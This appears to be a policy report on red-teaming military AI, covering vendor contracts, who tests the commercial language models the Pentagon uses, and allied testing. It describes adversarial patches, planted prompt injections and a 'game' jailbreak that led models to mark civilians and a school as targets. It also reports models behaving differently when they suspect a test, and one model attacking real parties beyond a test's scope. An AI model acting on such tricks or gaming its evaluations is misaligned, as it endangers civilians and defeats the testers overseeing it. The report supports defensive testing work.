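In spring 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 people, about 5% of its staff, on June 3. By then the Trump administration had announced cuts of more than $28 million to MITRE's contracts, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025). The public accounts don't show how many of the 442 worked on AI security.

The SEI cut 75 positions, a tenth of its workforce, on October 8, 2025. *CMU cuts 75 employees in its Software Engineering Institute* (Stepler, 2025) quotes a university spokeswoman who called the jobs a "variety of roles and titles" and didn't say how the loss would affect the institute's work. Higher Ed Dive reported that the university's vice president for research blamed changing federal priorities and the institute's unusual finances as an FFRDC.

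The layoffs came three months after the Pentagon renewed the SEI's contract for five years. Carnegie Mellon University gives the new contract's ceiling, the most that the government may spend, as $1.5 billion, compared with up to $2.7 billion for the previous one. The lower ceiling probably didn't force the layoffs, because it still allows an average of $300 million a year. Carnegie Mellon reported in February 2026 that the institute had received nearly $3 billion in total during the more than two decades under its departing director, Paul Nielsen, which is less than $150 million a year on average. Annual funding more than tripled over that period, so recent years must have been well above the average.

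It is hard to say how much either round of layoffs hurt AI testing, because the effect depends on who left. A group of a dozen specialists could lose one person with little effect, unless that person was the only one who understood how the drone's camera processes an image.

According to *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026), the 2026 review found no case for consolidating or eliminating the department's research centers, so it doesn't suggest that the Pentagon intends to close any of the four. The review also recommended better communication between the military's own laboratories, the FFRDCs and the UARCs. The military's own laboratories, which are separate from the four, would be natural partners in a field test, but they had lost about 14% of their staff, and the review describes those who remain as overworked.

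The table compares the four laboratories on their public record of attacking AI.

| Laboratory | Legal form | Main sponsor | Specialty | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Nonprofit company that runs FFRDCs, including the National Security Engineering Center | Pentagon research and engineering office, for that center | Catalog of attacks (ATLAS) and a tool for network teams (Arsenal) | More than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, from about 2020 |
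| SEI | FFRDC run by Carnegie Mellon University | Pentagon research and engineering office | Response to AI security incidents; how to organize red teams | Comparison of 168 papers, 2025; no attack success rates |
| Lincoln Laboratory | FFRDC run by MIT | Pentagon research and engineering office | Tools for testing and improving robustness | Free software and advice to NIST |
| APL | UARC of Johns Hopkins University | Navy | Backdoors, printed patches and, since 2026, building language models | Backdoor in an object detector and tests of patches at different angles, both 2021 |

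## What do commercial AI security firms sell to defense customers?

A program manager can also hire a company to attack an AI system, but few public contracts show the Pentagon doing this. The clearest examples are the contracts for DARPA's SABER program. Most of the other contracts pay for software that measures how well a model works or detects attacks on it. None of the companies described here appears to have published the results of an attack on a defense system.

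### Three products under one name

Companies sell quite different products as "AI security". In an *expert engagement*, a few specialists attack one system for a fixed period. They can study the drone's camera, ask a tank crew what it would do and invent an attack that nobody has published. Their findings start to go out of date when the Army retrains the model.

*Automated attack software* runs a library of known attacks. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes one product with more than 100 attack methods, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The product ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity and matches them to published security standards. According to GovConWire, an older product, VESPR Validate, produced a report after the user uploaded an algorithm and test data. The Army could run software like this after every round of retraining. But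 if all the uploaded photographs were from summer, the results wouldn't show how a drone using the algorithm performs in snow.

A *filter* checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use and blocks those that look like attacks. Sellers also call it a guardrail, an AI firewall or runtime protection. The headquarters could use one to remove planted instructions from web pages before its language model reads them.

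Someone still has to test the filter by attacking it. Suppose planted instructions work on the unprotected model 20% of the time and the filter stops nine out of ten of them. The attacker's success rate falls to 2%, but it returns to 20% if the attacker learns to write instructions that the filter misses. The headquarters needs both figures, so testers have to run the attacks with the filter on and off.

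### Companies with contracts to find weaknesses

DARPA is combining the companies it selected for SABER into one red team. It told bidders that a company with only network attack skills could compete, since other companies would supply the remaining skills. HigherGov lists a contract with Lockheed Martin for up to $4.7 million over two years from February 2026. The BAE Systems and Kitware contracts bring the total to about $12.6 million. DARPA's solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, is for research, so the drone's program manager can't simply order the same service.

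CalypsoAI had earlier received an Air Force award to find weaknesses in government AI. The award totaled $3.3 million, according to the contract record in Inknowvation's *Secure AI*, and began with a trial phase of about $50,000 in December 2019. The company proposed to measure how robust models were, both with and without access to their inner workings.

CalypsoAI also agreed to adapt VESPR Validate, its testing software, to radar images for the Air Force's center for analyzing foreign air and space threats, according to Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*. This is closer to testing the drone's vehicle recognizer than most commercial work, which concerns language models. The public accounts don't give the number of models the company attacked or its success rate.

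### Contracts for evaluation and protection

The CDAO buys evaluation, data and AI software from Scale AI. In February 2024, it gave the company a one-year contract to work out how to test language models. The method appears in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024):

1. People from the Defense Department help write questions and good answers to them.
2. Several layers of reviewers check that each answer is as good as one from a person in the military.
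3. The testers hold these examples back and use them to evaluate existing models.
4. They record the results on a model card, a short document that describes where the model works best.

Scale also wanted a model to alert officials when it went beyond the subjects the testers had covered. All of this measures ordinary performance, not resistance to attack.

In May 2026, the CDAO raised the ceiling of a broader agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) lists data labeling, software for building and testing models, and a generative AI platform for military operators under the agreement. The announcement doesn't mention red-teaming. On November 18, 2026, the Department of War announced that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as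 Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

HiddenLayer's defense work mostly involves detecting attacks. HiddenLayer (2023) announced a $1.25 million Air Force contract for its threat detection platform. A later contract, which HiddenLayer (2024) put at $1.8 million, also included research on attack methods. The University at Buffalo (2024), the company's partner in that research, confirmed the project and named four faculty members who would work on it.

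The Army also hired the security company SpiderOak to assess several drone makers in its Drone Dominance Program, according to SpiderOak's *Blue UAS Recognized Assessor to deliver supply chain and cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These assessments of suppliers and cybersecurity might find a dishonest parts supplier or an exposed update server, but SpiderOak doesn't describe them as attacks on the AI models aboard the drones.

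### Why the largest figures mean little

HiddenLayer (2025) announced a place on a Missile Defense Agency contract worth up to $151 billion. That ceiling covers all the companies on the contract combined, and a place only lets a company compete for orders. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026) counted 2,374 companies with places. HiddenLayer's Air Force contracts from October 2023 and April 2024 total about $3 million.

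Robust Intelligence (2022) described a similar arrangement with the Air Force as a contract "for up to $950,000,000", though it too was a right to compete against other companies. CalypsoAI's share of a $249 million testing agreement is also unknown. The source for that agreement is *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022), in which Paladin Capital Group, an investor in CalypsoAI, reproduces the company's own statement.

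In June 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had become "Awardable" in the CDAO's online marketplace. Officials decide this status by scoring a company's pitch video, which they make available to government buyers. The status lets buyers award a contract more quickly, but it isn't a contract and doesn't show that anyone has tested the product on a military system.

The table lists the main contracts. The entries for HiddenLayer, Robust Intelligence, Dynamo AI, SpiderOak and Kitware come mainly or entirely from the companies' own statements, as does the $500 million ceiling for Scale AI.

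| Company | Customer | Date | Value | Product | Owner in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | Air Force | From December 2019 | $3.3 million | Software to find weaknesses in models | Apparently F5 |
| CalypsoAI, with Noblis and i3 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which became part of the CDAO | March 2022 | Unknown share of up to $249 million | Testing and evaluation | Apparently F5 |
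| Robust Intelligence | Air Force | March 2022 | Right to compete for up to $950 million | Automated attacks and a filter | Cisco |
| HiddenLayer | Air Force | October 2023 | $1.25 million | Attack detection | Apparently independent |
| HiddenLayer | Air Force | April 2024 | $1.8 million | Attack detection and response, with research on attacks | Apparently independent |
| HiddenLayer | Missile Defense Agency | December 2025 | Right to compete for up to $151 billion | Security software for classified networks | Apparently independent |
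| Scale AI | CDAO | February 2024 | Not published | Evaluation of language models | Private shareholders |
| Scale AI | CDAO | September 2025, enlarged May 2026 | Up to $500 million | Data, AI platforms and evaluation | Private shareholders |
| Dynamo AI | Army | December 2025 | Not published | Evaluation software | Apparently independent |
| Battelle | Army | By February 2026 | $6.3 million | Software to find unpredictable behavior in autonomous systems | Nonprofit |
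| BAE Systems | DARPA | February 2026 | Up to $3.9 million | Attack techniques for SABER | Public shareholders |
| Lockheed Martin | DARPA | February 2026 | Up to $4.7 million | Attack techniques for SABER | Public shareholders |
| Kitware | DARPA | May 2026 | $4 million | Evaluation software and field tests for SABER | Apparently independent |
| SpiderOak | Army | March 2026 | Not published | Assessment of drone makers' suppliers and cybersecurity | Apparently independent |

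The Dynamo AI entry comes from Dynamo AI (2025), which says the company provides both evaluation and guardrails. CDO Magazine's *US Army Awards Contract to Develop AI Risk-Detection Software for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports the Battelle contract, which the Army awarded through another organization that manages such projects.

### How an engagement would work

No defense customer appears to have published a full account of a commercial attack on one of its models. If the Army hired a company to attack the drone's vehicle recognizer, the work would probably go like this:

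1. **Scope.** The Army and the company agree on the exact version of the model, the parts of the drone they will leave alone and what counts as a failure. "The drone misses a tank for ten seconds" is a better definition than "the model performs badly."
2. **Access.** The Army decides whether the specialists get the model file, permission to query it or only a drone to fly. If the file is secret, cleared specialists work on the Army's computers.
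3. **Baseline.** The company measures how often the model fails when nobody is attacking it. Without this figure, it could mistake an ordinary error for a successful attack.
4. **Attack.** Specialists use software to try many known attacks, then adapt the promising ones by hand and build a few physical disguises.
5. **Confirmation.** The team repeats each successful attack under new conditions and counts the failures as well as the successes.
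6. **Report.** The Army receives the attack files, the number of tries, the access each attack required and an estimate of how hard it would be for an enemy.
7. **Repair and retest.** The developers change the model or the system around it, and the company attacks again.

A retest that only replays old attacks can overstate how well a repair worked. Suppose a printed pattern hid a tank from the model on 60 of 200 passes, but on only 6 of 200 after the developers added pictures of that pattern to the training data. If the company then designs a new pattern against the retrained model and it works on 54 of 200 passes, the repair has achieved very little. The Army should therefore include paid time for designing new attacks in the original contract, because replaying the old ones costs much less and looks just as thorough in a schedule.

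The SABER contracts give a rough idea of the price. HigherGov estimates that BAE Systems' contract supports nine full-time workers, which comes to about $216,000 per worker per year. At that rate, four specialists would cost about $100,000 for six weeks. Flying the drone, printing the patterns and getting security clearances for the staff would cost extra. HigherGov may also have calculated the number of workers from the contract's value instead of counting employees.

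### What the Army gains by buying

Speed is the strongest argument for hiring a company. The Coast Guard needed almost three years to build a certified red team, while a company may already have specialists available. Scale's agreement lets any part of the department start a project without a new competition, and the CDAO pays some of the cost. A similar agreement for attacks on models would solve one of the program manager's main problems, finding time for them in the schedule. A crowdsourced contest can also be quick, but it suits a public language model better than a secret vehicle recognizer.

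A company also sees more models than a single military program does. If its specialists find a weakness in one customer's image model, they can check whether the drone's recognizer shares it. The company has a commercial reason to keep up with new attacks, since its customers can switch to a competitor.

How much this experience helps depends on the system. Commercial demand is moving toward language models that operate tools. HiddenLayer, for example, raised $100 million in September 2026 and plans to invest in protection for AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). A company with that focus could be very useful to the headquarters, whose language model resembles many commercial models, but it may know much less than a defense laboratory about finding tanks from the air.

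### What a company may be unable to provide

Secrecy weakens the advantage a security firm gets from seeing many models. HiddenLayer sells a version of its platform for classified networks with no outside connection, and promises that it can't see the customer's data unless the customer shares it. This protects the Army's model, but it also keeps the company from learning from an attack on that network. Someone also has to bring new attack methods onto the network by hand.

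Specialists without clearances can't read the intelligence reports that certified red teams receive, so they may spend weeks testing published attacks and miss a disguise that the enemy already uses. The Army could reduce this problem by giving them an unclassified list of the materials, heights and weather to test, although even that list might reveal what the Army knows.

Buyers also struggle to judge a company's skill when its methods are secret. Certification doesn't help because it covers only military cyber teams. Before hiring anyone, the Army could give each bidder ten harmless practice models and ask it to identify the five with backdoors. A company that guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of finding all five. The test would be better evidence than a pitch video, though it wouldn't measure skill with printed disguises.

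The Pentagon would need its own experts to design such a test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends red-teaming before deployment and having the department lead more of its testing instead of relying on "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations". Companies could still do much of the testing, but the department would choose the questions and keep the results.

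A firm's ownership can also change during a contract. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in October 2024 and used the firm's technology in its own AI security products. In November 2026, CrowdStrike, which sells protection for AI agents in use, agreed to buy the maker of the tool with more than 100 attacks for a reported $95 million. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes such purchases of AI specialists as a theme of the year.

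A larger owner may give the specialists more money and more models to study, but it may also try to sell a filter to the customer whose model they have broken. The more immediate risk for the Army may be that the new owner stops testing image models because language models are a bigger market. The drone's contract should therefore require the company to hand over its attack files and enough documentation for another team to repeat the tests.

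## Who tests the commercial language models that the military uses?

Several organizations examine parts of a commercial language model before troops use it, but none appears to be permanently responsible for attacking the finished military application. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI does not cover generative AI, and since January 2026 the department has been trying to deploy new models faster.

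### A 30-day target and eight companies

In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026) told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The CDAO must also treat this speed as a primary criterion when buying models. No unit has to switch to a new model within 30 days, although *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the order as a requirement to adopt new models in that time.

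The strategy still puts pressure on testers. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and the Secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.) The strategy also required the CDAO to set measures of deployment speed, usage and model "objectivity", but not of resistance to attack.

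The number of AI companies cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1, according to Kane and Chaudhry. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list because it wanted contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled the label illegal in August, but the dispute was still going on in October.

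More than three million people can use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, on unclassified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three models have cleared Impact Level 5, which means the hosting environment is fit for sensitive unclassified data. The clearance doesn't show that anyone has tried to make the models misbehave.

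### What the June memorandum orders

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, replacing a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. One of the new memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

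Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. Only Congress can appropriate money, and they are only partly right about the office. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to write a joint assurance strategy. The Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods by the same date. But the memorandum requires testing only in general terms and doesn't name anyone who must attack a particular model before troops use it.

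Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. That deadline comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum calls only for "rapid onboarding".

Two other provisions could help red teams. The NSA's center for AI security may hold joint red-team exercises with willing companies. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters because a test result applies only to the version the team attacked.

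### One model's path to the headquarters

Suppose the targeting headquarters wants a newly released model to summarize drone reports, web pages and captured documents for its commander. The model's developer can attack it first, with full access and usually before release. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks developers have a duty to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). Michael was mainly worried about hacking.

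Developers often test what a malicious user could do with a model. Anthropic's red team, for example, has studied whether models can do intelligence targeting work, such as linking online accounts that belong to the same person. A military headquarters also needs to know what an enemy could do to the model through a web page that the model reads.

The developer may then invite outsiders to test the model, but this step is optional. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent evaluator, reported on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. However, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

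In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with the major developers to test models before release. The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. An executive order of June 2 added a voluntary review before release and a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Neither the review nor the benchmark would show whether a planted sentence could make a model used in a military headquarters omit important information.

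An integrator, a company that connects the model to military data, is often the last organization to handle it before the military user does. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. An integrator typically writes the model's standing instructions and decides which documents it can read and which tools it can operate. The integrator is therefore well placed to test the whole application by attacking it, but no public rule appears to require this.

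| Who may attack the model | When | What they can test | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's red team | Before release, and later | The model, with full access | Military data and users |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK AISI | If the developer agrees | Dangerous abilities and misbehavior | The military application |
| CAISI | Before release, by agreement | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | A remit for military targeting |
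| NSA | In joint exercises with willing companies | Security, including against theft | A public duty to test each model |
| CDAO, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November | Before or after it offers the model to users | Performance, objectivity and, if it chooses, attacks | A published red-team service |
| Integrator | While building the application | The model with its data, tools and instructions | Distance from its own product |

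A good test result for the model doesn't carry over to the application. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that tests of military targeting should cover the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. Suppose planted sentences make the model omit the bridge from 10% of its summaries. If the screen also shows the original drone reports and the staff notice eight of every ten omissions, the commander is misled 2% of the time. If the integrator has let the model delete reports it considers irrelevant, the staff may have nothing left to check. A test of the model alone would show a 10% omission rate in both cases.

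### What public tests have measured

Most published tests of these models in military settings measure ability or judgment. Boyce (2026) describes a pilot at the Army War College in which faculty gave four commercial models the college's oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes a war-game study in which three models played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis and used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every simulation. Neither test included an enemy trying to corrupt what the models read.

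The most relevant recent study is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from an independent evaluation company. Its researchers asked whether commercial models would help find targets, and whether a simple trick would overcome any refusal. They used 14 models from eight developers in three settings:

- **Drone images.** The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armored vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They took pictures from almost 200 camera positions and asked the models to mark targets.
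- **A long survey.** The models reported whether people were visible at a series of places. After a positive report, the model saw the aftermath of a strike. In one published example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, although an aftermath picture followed 20 of its reports.
- **Satellite images.** The models marked and ranked targets in real pictures of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

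The United States bombed that school on February 28, 2026, killing at least 157 people, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). News reports indicate that AI played some part in the operation, but the Pentagon had issued no statement by mid-July.

Vals AI tricked the models by telling them that they were playing a game. The drone figures below come from Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026), and the Minab figures from EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

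| Model | What it did | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target in drone images | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target in drone images | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the Minab school | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 34% |

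Each Minab figure rests on 32 trials. The change for Claude Opus 5.5 is a single trial, which is not evidence of an effect. GPT-6 Astra's count rose from zero to nine with the game story. If the story made no difference, all nine would fall in the game trials only about once in 1,000 times. But the pictures all show one place, so the study can't show how often these models would mark schools elsewhere.

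Vals AI didn't measure accuracy in a deployed weapon, compliance with the law of war or performance in US military workflows. It considered general-purpose models too slow and large for live targeting aboard a drone. It thought a more immediate danger was that someone would use them to label battlefield footage and train a smaller targeting model on the labels. Anthropic and OpenAI told TechCrunch that they were working on safeguards.

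The military would also score some of these answers differently. Vals AI treats a model's agreement to mark a tank as a missing safeguard, while *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals of legitimate military questions as failures. Marking the school is wrong by either standard. A test for the headquarters should therefore report separately how often the model refuses lawful requests, misses real targets and marks protected people or buildings. According to gentic.news, the ARMOR 2025 benchmark at least starts from military law, with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations.

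In the Vals AI study, the attacker is the user and can type anything. An enemy of the headquarters can reach the model only through the text and images it is given, and may want the model to refuse requests. A planted sentence claiming that a request is illegal might stop the model from producing summaries when the staff need them. The study doesn't test this, though a red team could do so in an afternoon.

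### Models that suspect a test

In late 2026, even a well-designed test of a language model has a new weakness, because the model may detect signs that it is being tested. Monitoring the model in use may not make up for this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release evidence that several properties needed for monitoring AI systems are weakening.

Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but it could hide a serious problem. If a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of trials, misbehaves at rate $r_1$ when it does and at rate $r_0$ when it doesn't, testers will measure

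$$r = s\,r_1+(1-s)\,r_0$$

Suppose the model misbehaves on 10% of the tasks it classifies as real work, but on only 1% of those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies nine out of ten test tasks as likely tests, testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 1.9%. The headquarters would then expect roughly one bad answer in 50 but get one in ten.

Nobody has published good values for $r_1$ and $r_0$. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 found that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) criticizes the company in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for barely estimating how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

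A model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. In nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its victims were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. The game story in the Vals AI study seems to work similarly.

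Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the UK AISI disagree about whether training improved them or they noticed they were being tested.

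The headquarters could reduce the problem by testing the model inside the real application, using last month's reports with one sentence planted in them. The model would then have fewer clues that it was being tested. The Army drone's vehicle recognizer doesn't have this problem because it only labels vehicles and can't reason about whether it is being tested.

### The Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It was still only a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8. The defense secretary would have 180 days after it passed to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to:

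- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate;
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that they are material.

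Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insiders, while Gillibrand stresses the lack of guardrails on powerful AI. A red team could use the reports to decide where to start. If a developer disclosed that its model followed instructions hidden in spreadsheets, the headquarters could try the same attack on its own application that week. But none of the provisions Vincent describes would require the Pentagon to run an attack, and a company can report only the weaknesses it knows about. The bill's threshold would also exclude smaller suppliers.

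### Speed or testing first?

The Department of War argues for adopting new models quickly because rivals are improving too and troops shouldn't work with models that are months or years old. Its strategy also favors learning from use, with feedback from operators within days. Speed could also help security, since a newer model may resist attacks that work on the old one. Waiting six months for a perfect test could leave the headquarters with the weaker model.

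After the Pentagon signed its first four frontier AI contracts in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than those deals allowed. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers, but warn that operators learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped its failures, in which case fast deployment would produce little actual use. Operator feedback is also a poor way to discover an attack designed to go unnoticed, because an officer who doesn't know a bridge exists can't report that the model left it out of a summary.

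Thirty days is enough for some tests. Software can send a language model 30,000 hostile prompts in about a day, whereas the same number of drone passes would take 3,000 hours. Watching real staff use the application at a wartime pace takes longer, and each new version needs to be tested again. If the headquarters ran ten applications and each moved to a new model four times a year, it would need 40 retests a year. At four weeks each, that would be full-time work for three teams.

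The headquarters could instead replay its saved attacks automatically on every new version and reserve the full test for applications that affect strikes. If two of the ten applications affected strikes, they would need eight full tests a year, which one team could handle. The other eight applications could change models within the 30 days, while those two kept the old version until the team finished testing.

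## How do allies test defense AI, alone and together?

America's allies have attacked self-driving military vehicles in a joint trial at least once, in South Australia in 2023, but they haven't published how well the attacks worked. Most of their other public work on the security of military AI is research or advice. Britain probably has the fullest public record of any ally.

### Who attacks AI for Britain

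The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, takes part in field trials and pays companies, including Advai, to attack AI. From 2020 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government office that funds new technology, paid Advai to develop attacks on image and language models and defenses against those attacks. Advai then worked with Dstl on printed patterns. In DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, Advai's chief executive, David Sully, says a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle.

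In a second phase, Advai designed some patterns with access to the model's inner workings and others without it, and made them resemble existing patterns. An operator watching the drone's video might notice a garish patch even if the model missed the vehicle. A pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage could fool both the operator and the model.

DASA published this account to promote its own investment and gave no success rates, distances or weather conditions. The account is good evidence that people in Britain can build such attacks, but it doesn't show how often the attacks would hide a real van from a real drone.

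Another British exercise attacked the process of building a model. The National Cyber Security Centre based its *Principles for the security of machine learning* on "red teaming" a generic machine-learning workflow. Roke, the contractor, mapped the access that each kind of attack needs and found that many attacks depend on the same few weak points. For the Army's drone, one such point might be the server that stores the training photographs. An intruder could swap labels, plant a backdoor or steal the pictures, so better access controls on that server would hinder all three attacks. But a generic workflow doesn't include a specific camera or enemy, so each program still has to test its own system.

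The newest British body is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO conference in November 2024. Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast (LASR, 2024). The government put in £8.22 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*.

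Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes related research at Belfast, including formal verification of AI on autonomous vehicles. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. For example, a proof might show that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can alter the label on a given photograph. A red team can't establish that by trying attacks, because it might miss one that works. But the proof wouldn't cover mud or netting, which change the picture far more.

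LASR says it connects researchers with industry, shares their findings and helps bring security products to market. Military programs could find specialists through it, but it doesn't advertise a team they can book. The UK AI Security Institute, which found that a new language model often showed signs of suspecting a test, concentrates on advanced commercial models.

### What Britain's rules require

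The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to image recognition in surveillance systems, so it would cover a British version of the drone. The program would have to analyze how an enemy could mislead the model or poison its training data. A separate team would check the model's performance on data that the developers hadn't used. If the drone were a civilian product, the program would also have to identify how military use differs, including the greater risk of deliberate attack.

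These security rules require analysis, but they don't require a red team to carry out the attacks. The program must report all remaining *known* vulnerabilities to the person who owns the risk. A team could comply after analyzing printed patterns only in theory, without ever flying over one, and still know very little about the danger. Requiring the team to report which attacks it tried, and how often each worked, would close much of this gap.

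The ministry describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The second part, which contains guidance, isn't available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with Dstl. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet turn the duty to keep monitoring a model into concrete requirements. That matters for a drone whose model changes every few months.

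AI that the ministry buys must meet the same standard as AI it develops itself, as defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). This is hard to achieve. In a report on AI for UK national security, CETaS (2024), a research center at the Turing Institute, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of buying from industry. A later paper by CETaS and Imperial College London found limits on both the supply of and the demand for AI assurance services, according to techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security*. British program managers may therefore have as much trouble finding testers as their American counterparts do.

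### Australia, Canada and smaller programs

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group is the clearest example of an allied body that attacks other countries' systems in tests. Its scientists supplied the attacks in the 2023 vehicle trial. They have also studied attacks on the models that protect computer networks, in a project that involved two universities and Data61, part of the national science agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security*, by Abraham, de Vel and Montague, describes the planning of that project.

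Testing by scientists doesn't guarantee that every system is red-teamed before troops get it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes an independent review within the armed forces for high-risk systems, with red-teaming to find failures that ordinary tests might miss. The proposal suggests that such reviews aren't yet routine.

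Canada and New Zealand sent scientists to a five-nation AI experiment in Australia, but no test attack that either country ran alone on a military AI system appears to be public. Canada also works with Britain and DARPA on a program that trains AI to defend networks, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Collaborates with UK and Canadian Government Partners*. An intruder could try to deceive this AI, so it would need red-teaming too. The Dutch research organization TNO has studied the vulnerabilities of AI used in cyber operations in *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (2023).

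### Five vehicles under attack

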